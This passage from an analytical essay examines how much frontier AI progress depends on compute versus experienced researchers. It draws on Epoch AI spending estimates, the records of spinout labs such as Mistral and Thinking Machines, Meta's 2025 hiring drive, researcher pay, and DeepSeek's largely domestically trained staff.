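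These figures depend on a bold extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the group projected its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the benefit of compute grew during the period they studied. The two results are compatible because both of the big changes came before October 2022, but we don't know whether more recent secrets depend on scale in the same way.

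*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the work of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which seems too strong for such small experiments. It does offer a helpful formula for the extreme case, which in our notation is

*E* = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*

A lab with *C* = 4 and *A* = 10, in suitable units, has an effective compute of 4 × 4 = 16. If it hires researchers who raise *A* to 20, its effective compute is still 16, because the lab is too small to use their methods. If it doubles its chips instead, its effective compute rises to 8 × 8 = 64. Real labs are somewhere between this case and simple multiplication, since Gundlach and colleagues also found improvements that help at every scale. But the formula shows why the same recruits could be worth less to a spinout with modest resources, such as Mistral, than to a company with as many chips as Meta.

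### Compute also buys know-how

Labs learn what works by running experiments, which use most of the compute labs devote to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It based this estimate on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

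The final training runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The exact share is uncertain, but the final runs would still account for less than half of the total even if Epoch AI had underestimated their cost by a factor of four.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

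If most of the cost is exploration, someone who already knows the results could save a new lab a great deal. At OpenAI's 2024 spending levels, a new lab whose recruits let it skip half of the exploration would spend $2.75 billion instead of $5 billion. If it could skip everything except the final runs, it would spend $500 million, but that figure is unrealistically low because the lab would still have to generate synthetic data and test its own software. Recruits also remember only a fraction of the experiments, and some results apply only to their old employer's systems.

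Denain and Wu used their data to test whether companies that follow the leaders can skip experiments and so spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai divides its compute much as OpenAI does. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, so MiniMax may have learnt from the leaders' models rather than from their former staff. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it doesn't show how much a follower can save.

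Small-scale experiments can't always replace a veteran researcher's experience. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that looks unimpressive in a small model may also prove very valuable in a large one. Labs need expensive large-scale tests to find out either way, so a cap on compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models. A researcher who has seen the results can share some of them with a company that could never have afforded the tests.

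This makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly between compute and people. Part of a frontier lab's efficiency today comes from chips it paid for last year, and researchers who leave take some of that efficiency with them. But the lab can keep buying more chips. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a researcher who left at the end of 2024 would have missed more experimental work in 2025 than OpenAI had paid for in 2024.

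## What happened when frontier researchers left to found new labs?

The best-known labs founded by people who left a frontier lab are Mistral, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. All five had veterans from the start, but they could afford very different amounts of compute and didn't all set out to build the same thing.

### Mistral's first five months

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had co-written the paper on the Chinchilla scaling laws. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, where they and twelve colleagues had written the paper on LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released to researchers that February. The paper showed that a small model keeps improving when trained on far more text than the Chinchilla laws recommend for its size. Training a small model this way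 takes more compute than training a larger one to the same performance, but the finished model costs less to run.

Investors put €105 million into Mistral in June 2023, when the company was about two months old and had no product. In late September it released Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. In Mistral's own tests, the model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice as large, on every benchmark. It scored about 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while the Llama 2 model of the same size scored about 45%. Two other 7-billion-parameter models released earlier that year, one from the Californian company MosaicML and one from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had scored 26% or 27% in Meta's tests, barely better than guessing.

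Neither of those teams grew out of a frontier lab, so this compares teams with and without veterans, but only very roughly. Mistral came months later and could read Meta's papers on both generations of Llama. It also never disclosed how much text it trained on. Training on more text takes more compute, so part of its advantage may have come from chips.

Mistral could afford the chips for a model of this size. Meta reported that training Llama 2 13B took about 370,000 hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $740,000, less than 1% of what Mistral had raised. Mistral's experiments would have added to the cost, but it had plenty of money left for them.

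Most of the facts the founders needed were already public, in the Chinchilla and LLaMA papers and in other researchers' publications on the design features that Mistral advertised. The founders probably added skill in choosing and cleaning text and in getting a training system to work quickly. Mistral said it had assembled its team and built its software and data pipeline from scratch in about three months. If so, the founders brought this skill in their heads rather than in files.

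The company kept up its early pace for a while. In February 2024, ten months after its founding, it released Mistral Large and claimed that GPT-4 was the only better model that developers could pay to use.

### How far Mistral has fallen behind

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2* gives Mistral's best model of July 2024 a score of 128, with a 90% confidence interval of 122 to 131. An update released that November scored 129 and ranked 11th of the 93 models on the index at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released two days later also scored 129.

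After 19 months, Mistral had matched OpenAI's standard model. But o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had already scored almost 137 in September. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At 14 points a year, Mistral's 8-point deficit equalled six or seven months of progress.

Mistral released its first reasoning model in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI's. Its founders couldn't have brought the method for training such a model with them, because they had worked at other companies and left before OpenAI's reasoning models appeared. A shortage of chips may also have delayed Mistral, but it also lacked knowledge that became public only in January 2025, when DeepSeek described its method.

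A lab's lag in months is the time since the frontier's trend line passed the lab's best score on the index. By this measure, Mistral was 4.6 months behind in July 2024 and 17.8 months behind in February 2026. The second figure may be too high, because the measured lag grows every day until a new model gets a score, even if the lab already has a better model that nobody has added to the index.

Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about a trillion parameters, 49 to 52 billion of them active. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the preview version a score of 38 on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, this made it the best model from outside the United States and China. But at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher,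 and the best of them, from the phone maker Xiaomi, scored 46.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mistral's Large 4 trails the best open-weight models, so the company is probably more than four months behind the frontier, perhaps much more.

A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain this. One of the five Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 42 with less than a third of Large 4's parameters and about a third as many active ones. Z.ai could still have used more training compute if it trained the model on much more text. If it didn't use more compute, it had better data or better methods, or it trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one.

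Three more weeks of training improved Large 4's coding and cyber-defence scores before Mistral released the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral now calls it the best open model built in the West and is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral also emphasises that it trained the model in Europe and that customers can run it on their own machines. Customers who care most about these features may accept a model some months behind the best.

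### Anthropic and xAI

Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 and on scaling laws at OpenAI. They left around the end of 2020, and within a year Anthropic had published experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters, a little under a third of GPT-3's size. Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023, but it had trained an early version in 2022 and chosen not to release it, so the release date overstates how long its researchers needed to build it.

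Anthropic had raised about $1 billion by the time it released Claude. It has now raised $141 billion, far more than the roughly €2.8 billion from Mistral's main funding rounds up to the end of 2025. It also obtained $63 billion in debt to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*. In November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's newest model was three points behind on that index and tied with it on Epoch AI's, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

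Investors kept giving Anthropic more money after seeing what it had built, and customers paid to use its models, so its compute is partly a result of its know-how.

xAI obtained a great deal of compute much sooner. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, a month before Mistral, with eleven researchers and engineers, most of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. Eight months later it announced Grok-1, which it said was better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but not as good as GPT-4. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Its lag on Epoch AI's index then fell from 11.5 months in April 2025 to one month in July, when it released Grok 4.

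xAI has kept releasing models steadily since then, but it has not stayed at the front. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Grok 4.5 among the main releases of July 2026, and Grok 4.7 had followed by October. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, Google came next, and no Grok model led any of the nine tests. In a one-line entry in the contents list of *AI #196*, Mowshowitz suggests that SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, should "give up and serve the compute", presumably to other developers. This is only an aside, but it reflects how far xAI's standing had slipped relative to its supply of chips.

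Meta's record is an even clearer sign that chips are not enough. Meta had far more chips than Mistral, but in February 2026 it was 19.5 months behind on Epoch AI's index, slightly further behind than Mistral.

### Two labs that took longer to release a model

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and the company raised $1 billion within four months. Its total funding has since reached $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to *Economist* figures cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion and suggested a first product might be close. SSI does not appear to have released a model by December 2026.

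SSI has gone thirty months without releasing a public model, but it never promised one. According to its website, its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. The company may have strong models that it uses only for research, but outsiders can't tell. The lack of a public model is therefore very weak evidence about how much know-how Sutskever and his colleagues brought with them.

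Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She brought about twenty former OpenAI employees with her, including the researcher John Schulman, and raised $2 billion before the company had a product, according to Verdict. In October 2025 the company released its first product, Tinker, which helps customers adapt language models to their own needs. It released the first model of its own, Inkling, in July 2026, 17 months after the founding.

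Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual approximation, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as Microsoft AI's run. The company completed this very large run on its first public attempt, with no earlier model of its own.

Thinking Machines Lab's model, Inkling, was good but not outstanding. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommends it as a base that customers can adapt. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) also describes it as a model for companies to fine-tune. On one leaderboard, where people compare web applications without knowing which model made them, Inkling tied with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier.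 It was only three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 76 behind the leader. This is a single, fairly narrow test, so the tie doesn't mean Inkling was only five months behind overall.

In November Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, which has 17 billion active parameters. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes the company's claim that the model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis had introduced version 5 of the index ten days earlier, so the score is presumably from that version. If so, Thinking Machines was within a point of the best open-weight models available in late October, but 34 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

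Inkling 2 Small's 31 is not directly comparable with the 38 that Mistral Large 4 scored in October, because the two scores come from different versions of the index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 45 on version 4.3.2 and only 32 on version 5, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones. GLM-5.3 was seven points ahead of Large 4 on the old version but only one point ahead of Inkling 2 Small on the new one. This suggests that Thinking Machines has overtaken Mistral, although Large 4 has had three more weeks of training since its test and the two versions measure somewhat different abilities.

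### What Thinking Machines lost when its founders left

Thinking Machines built Inkling while losing many of the people investors had backed. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, citing Business Insider, reports that 13 of the 42 founding team members had left by spring 2026, including three of the six co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, Mint reported that OpenAI had rehired Thinking Machines' former chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, along with fellow co-founder Luke Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left later. She said that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job, Axios reports.

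Many people left about a year after joining. Technology companies usually give employees their first shares after twelve months, so leaving earlier is expensive. The timing suggests that some of those who left had been waiting for their shares, not that the project went wrong at that point.

The departures evidently didn't stop the lab from training a large model, since it released Inkling six months after losing its chief technology officer. This was probably because more than two-thirds of the founding team stayed and the lab could hire experienced replacements. Its staff grew from just over 40 to more than 150 in a year. The new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, had helped create PyTorch, the software many researchers use to train models. This fits the earlier conclusion that a lab needs experienced people in each specialty more than it needs any particular group.

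The losses may still have slowed the company down. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and weaken the trust that research teams depend on. Inkling might have come out sooner, or been better, if Zoph and Metz had stayed. We can't estimate any delay because the company never announced a schedule.

xAI had a similar experience. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, and it continued to release models. Both labs suggest that founders matter most in the first year or so. By then they have hired other people, and much of what they know is in the lab's code and in the habits of its staff.

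### The five labs compared

A "competitive" model here is one that roughly matched or beat well-known models of its size or type when it came out. This loose standard includes Mistral 7B and Inkling, though neither was the best model of its time.

| Lab | Founded | Founders' main former employers | Funding before its first model | Time to a competitive public model | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
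| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | About $1 billion | About 26 months (Claude) | First on the Artificial Analysis index in November |
| xAI | March 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft | Not disclosed | 8 months (Grok-1) | Outside the top six models in October |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | €105 million | 5 months (Mistral 7B) | Behind at least five Chinese open-weight models in October |
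| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | $7–8 billion so far | None after 30 months | No public model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | OpenAI | $2 billion | 17 months (Inkling) | Close to the best downloadable models, far behind the leaders |

The times in the table are for different achievements. Mistral spent its five months on a small model that would have cost perhaps a million dollars to train once. Thinking Machines spent 17 months on a model with almost six times as many active parameters, and also built a commercial product in that time. Anthropic's 26 months include a period when it had a working model but kept it private.

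Even so, three of the four labs that released models had something respectable within a year and a half, and Anthropic had trained large models within a year. In the comparison at the start, these times are values of *T*ᵥ, the time a team with veterans needs. They show that a few experienced people with enough money can get a new lab working quickly, but not how much time the experience saved, because we don't know *T*₀, the time a similar team without veterans would have taken, for any of the five. The weak models from MosaicML and Abu Dhabi suggest that the difference was considerable in early 2023, but today's newcomers have much better published recipes.

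The new labs' later records fit the statistical finding that compute explains most of the progress of the best models over several years. Anthropic and Mistral both had good researchers, but Anthropic then obtained enormous amounts of compute and is at the frontier, while Mistral had much less and fell behind. xAI's lag almost disappeared in the year after its large data centre opened. But xAI has since lost ground, and Meta fell behind despite having plenty of chips. A lab seems to need a lot of compute to stay near the frontier, but it also has to keep discovering how to use it or hiring people who know.

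### Labs that are missing from the record

These five labs are famous because investors funded them, so they are a poor sample of what happens when researchers leave. Someone with the same knowledge as Mistral's founders but no reputation might never have raised €105 million for a first model, and we wouldn't have heard of them. We therefore can't tell whether Mistral's speed was typical of people with its founders' experience.

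Results across a wider group of labs are less impressive. According to *Economist* figures that Singh cites, researchers founded 29 such labs over two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Many were young, though, and Thinking Machines had no model of its own at 16 months either. A lack of money may also have held them back. Together, the 29 labs had raised enough to pay for about 15 months of Anthropic's compute at its spending rate in the first half of 2026.

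Looking only at spinouts that still train large models leaves out labs that stopped competing, such as Inflection, which a co-founder of DeepMind started in 2022. Inflection had experienced staff and chips, raised about $1.5 billion, and trained models that it compared with GPT-4, but Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in 2024.

Other founders never meant to build a better general-purpose language model. Yann LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which works on world models, systems that simulate the physical world. Lacking a competitor to Claude does not make his lab or SSI a failure.

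Funding is also a weaker sign of know-how because investors trust reputations. SSI was valued at $32 billion without a product. H Company, a French lab founded by people from Google DeepMind, raised $220 million in early funding, and three of its five co-founders then left over what Verdict calls "operational differences". Investors in both had to judge the founders mainly by their earlier work, much of which they had done with large teams and their employers' chips. Someone with an excellent record at Google may not be able to repeat it elsewhere, and investors may find this out only after they have invested.

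## What happened when companies with ample compute hired experienced researchers?

Unlike the founders of new labs, who had know-how before they had chips, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already owned vast data centres when they hired people who had trained models elsewhere in 2024 and 2025. Their own models trailed those of the best labs. These cases come closest to a test of what people add when compute is already there, although all three companies kept buying chips after the hires.

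### Meta before the hiring

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and the smaller Scout. It entered a special version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. That version at first ranked second, but the version that developers could download came 32nd. Meta then postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, and released no new frontier model for a year. *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), an AFP report in ETV Bharat, describes the Llama models as having lagged behind the rest of the industry.

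A lack of chips doesn't explain this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company would have about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024. Microsoft AI later pretrained its trillion-parameter model on 8,192 newer chips.

Meta already had experienced researchers, since it had trained three generations of Llama. Its new hires added knowledge of how the leading labs did things.

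In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. At the end of that month Mark Zuckerberg announced 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. By late August, the press had reported a total of more than 50, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. Several of the most prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Even so, Meta had hired more veterans than the twenty or thirty a new lab might need to have some depth in every specialty.

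### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after most of the hiring. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points on the Intelligence Index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release.

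That conclusion was too generous. Maverick doesn't reason at length before answering, so part of the 34-point rise came from adding extended reasoning, which every leading lab already used. Artificial Analysis also revises its index often. By July, a new edition scored the same Muse Spark model at 43 and GPT-5.4, one of the two leaders in April, at 51.

The table groups the scores by edition because no edition covers every Muse model. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

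| Index edition | Meta's model and release | Score | A leading model at the time | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | Muse Spark (April) | 43 | GPT-5.4 | 51 | 8 |
| July–August | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| July–August | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 57 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 6 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 |
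| October | Muse Wonder Full (October) | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |

Between April and August, Meta's score rose by 11 points, but the best competing score rose by 10, so the gap narrowed by only one point. Meta closed most of the remaining gap in September and October, more than a year after the hiring.

The two-point gap in October may understate how far Meta was behind. When the harder version 5 of the index came out later that month, no Meta model was in the top six. On the November index, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model, while Claude Fable 5.2, which is two months newer, scores 65. The older tests may have been too easy to separate the best models from those just behind them.

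### Did the people or the chips do it?

Meta added people and chips at the same time. Its capital spending rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. When Muse Spark came out, Meta planned to spend $115–135 billion in 2026, according to daily.dev.

The first Muse Spark is still fairly good evidence that the researchers Meta hired mattered, because the model was small. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta used it to check its design and training methods before building larger models. Meta says, and LabIndex repeats, that the new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick with about a tenth of the compute. Doubling the number of chips could not have produced that gain directly, although it could have made the experiments behind it possible.

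Muse Spark came out a year after Llama 4, and Epoch AI's reviewer guessed that methods across the field improve about tenfold a year. If that guess is right, Meta's tenfold gain was about what a competent lab should have achieved by keeping up. If the true rate is threefold, Meta gained roughly another factor of three, which would be a substantial contribution from the new team.

Compute probably matters more in the later models. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on agent tasks than the trend among the Muse Spark models would predict, and that Meta attributes this to a stronger underlying model. This is consistent with the recruits first developing better methods on small models and Meta then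 applying them with far more chips.

Other labs also caught up in 2026 without hiring on Meta's scale. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57 that month, six points more than Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's recruits may have saved it a lot of time, but a lab could get that close to the frontier without hiring fifty people from its American competitors.

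Management could also have made a difference. Wang's group had a new structure, direct support from Zuckerberg and permission to start over. Some of Meta's existing researchers might have done much better under the same conditions, and we can't separate the effect of those conditions from the effect of what the recruits knew.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Xiaomi and Tencent

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and took 17 months to release a large general-purpose model of its own. That model, MAI-1-preview, ranked 13th on LMArena when it came out in August 2025. Microsoft AI followed it in 2026 with a more capable model, described in a long technical report, but that model was also short of the frontier.

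Microsoft's slow start is weak evidence about the recruits' know-how. Mustafa Suleyman, who led Inflection before running Microsoft AI, said Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train until the companies revised the contract in October 2025. Microsoft could also sell OpenAI's models in the meantime, so it had less reason to hurry than Meta did.

Amazon hired David Luan and about two-thirds of the staff of his start-up, Adept, in June 2024. Luan had been a vice-president at OpenAI, and Adept built agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Nine months after the hires, his new laboratory at Amazon released a preview of Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser. The team therefore produced results quickly in its own specialty. Amazon's general-purpose Nova models, released in December 2024, came mainly from a group that already existed.

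Xiaomi has the most striking results. In November 2025 Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher who had helped develop one of its models, confirmed that she had joined Xiaomi's MiMo team. By 7 June 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 51.5, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the ranking. By October Xiaomi had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index.

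Luo can't be credited with all of this. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in April 2025, months before Luo confirmed that she worked there, so it already had a working team. Xiaomi's engineers could also read DeepSeek's detailed published accounts of its methods, and Luo's contribution may have been knowing which parts were hard to reproduce.

In December 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Six months later, no Tencent model ranked in the top 14 of the 85 models on the MEO Advisors list. It is too early to count this as a failure, since Meta had released nothing six months after its own hiring.

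The same list has no Amazon or Microsoft model in the first 14 places either, about two years after those companies hired their teams. Plenty of chips and experienced researchers were evidently not enough to bring a company to the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft also had large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that can offer its customers the best models without building them may prefer to use its chips to run those models.

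### What pay reveals

Companies' offers to researchers are another clue to what their know-how is worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The press also reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines a package that might have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that account, and the value of such a package depends heavily on the share price.

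Very high pay can make sense even if a researcher improves results only slightly. Suppose a company spends *S* dollars a year on compute, and a new recruit raises what it gets from each dollar by a fraction *p*. The recruit saves the company the cost of buying the same improvement with more chips, which is

value per year = *p* × *S*

Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, so a recruit who brought a 1% improvement would be worth about $720 million a year. This is an upper estimate, because Meta also uses its data centres to choose advertisements and answer users' queries. If a quarter of the spending went on developing models, the recruit would be worth $180 million a year.

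At a lab that spends $100 million a year on compute, the same 1% is worth $1 million. The researcher's knowledge is the same in both jobs, but the larger company has 720 times as much compute spending to apply it to. High pay therefore shows that people and compute multiply each other's value, not that people can replace compute. If they could, the labs with the fewest chips would have the most reason to bid for researchers.

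Pay also depends on who else is available. If the company could hire someone slightly less able who would raise the yield by 0.9%, the better candidate is worth only $72 million more. A very large offer may mean that a researcher knows a great deal, or just that very few other people know the same things. According to Axios, some researchers think their expertise will command a premium only briefly, because AI systems may eventually do more of their work.

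An offer that pays out over several years is only weak evidence that the employer wants continuing judgment and skill, rather than a few unpublished facts that a new hire could pass on in the first week. Technology companies pay nearly everyone in shares that arrive over several years, and a company buying a competitor's secrets would be unlikely to admit it. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple's lawsuit alleges OpenAI used internal codenames to draw confidential information out of people it was considering hiring.

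Employers have reasons to pay more than a recruit's know-how is worth. Hiring a competitor's researcher keeps that person from working for the competitor, and a famous name can persuade others to join. Researchers told Axios that besides salary, they care about access to compute, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach, so a company with few chips might have to offer more money for the same person.

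### Did departures set the former employers back?

If a researcher's knowledge existed only in that person's head, the old employer would lose whatever the new one gained. Recent departures from Google are a test of this. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, and within the same week John Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer's departure is more relevant to language models, since Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. In August, Jeff Dean left Google to found Discovery Loop.

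Google's results did look poor that summer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led the Artificial Analysis index by four points in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Fortune (2026) reports that by early September Google's best model was in tenth place, and Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had promised for June, still hadn't been released.

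The decline started before anyone left, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already fourth on the MEO Advisors list of 7 June, four points behind the leader. A model due that month must also have been nearly finished. The delay may have had nothing to do with the departures, or Shazeer may have left partly because the project was going badly.

Google then recovered, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, about four months after Shazeer's announcement and two months after Dean left. Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it in November. FutureSearch had noted in August, when Google was about 15 points behind, that two earlier Gemini models had taken first place on release. Long gaps followed by large jumps seem normal for Google, with or without Shazeer.

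OpenAI lost far more people in 2025, first to Thinking Machines and then to Meta. It still released GPT-5 that August and had the second-best model on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. A large lab can apparently survive such losses, as Thinking Machines did on a smaller scale, and it can also hire from its competitors. Most of what the departing researchers knew remained known at OpenAI, so Meta could gain that knowledge without OpenAI losing it.

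Four months may be too short to judge the effect on Google, because Shazeer and Dean probably helped make the main decisions behind Gemini 4 before they left. Meta's history suggests that losing researchers could take longer to affect a company's models. By May 2025, 11 of the first LLaMA paper's 14 authors had reportedly left Meta, including two of Mistral's founders, who left in 2023. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were still among the best open-weight models when Meta released them. Llama 4 disappointed about two years after those founders left, but by then Meta had also changed the model's design and reorganised its teams.

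## How did DeepSeek catch up without founders from a frontier lab?

Nearly all the companies in the last two sections had or hired people who had trained models at a frontier lab. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, apparently had none when it started in mid-2023. About 18 months later, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. We can therefore use DeepSeek, unlike the spinouts, to roughly estimate *T*₀, the time a team without veterans needs to catch up.

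### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, founded the fund in 2015, according to ChinaTalk. High-Flyer paid for the lab itself and was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024, cites the analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 newer chips.

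DeepSeek had money, chips and presumably some engineers who knew how to run large clusters, but no experience of training frontier models. Its first staff could draw on skills from a related field, as some Manhattan Project physicists drew on amateur radio.

Liang said he hired mostly new graduates from top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. He said nobody on the team behind V2, the company's May 2024 model, had returned to China from overseas.

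In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) checked the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers, 271 of them with known affiliations. Of those, 145 (54%) had only been at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before.

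The American share may be too high, because OpenAlex can confuse people with the same name. The study's list of American employers includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and Pfizer, all unlikely employers for language-model researchers. The study also shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but the interviewer describes his background as entirely local. Such mistakes mostly add foreign affiliations, so the true share of authors trained only in China could be higher.

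An American university is also very different from a frontier lab. The list of 65 American institutions includes Google once, as a current affiliation, and doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. DeepSeek's authors could have learned a good deal about research while in the United States, but few if any could have learned how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

DeepSeek's researchers did have research experience, though. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 system card. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501. DeepSeek is evidence of what very able researchers can do without frontier-lab experience, and less talented ones might have taken much longer.

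### Where Liang thinks the advantage lies

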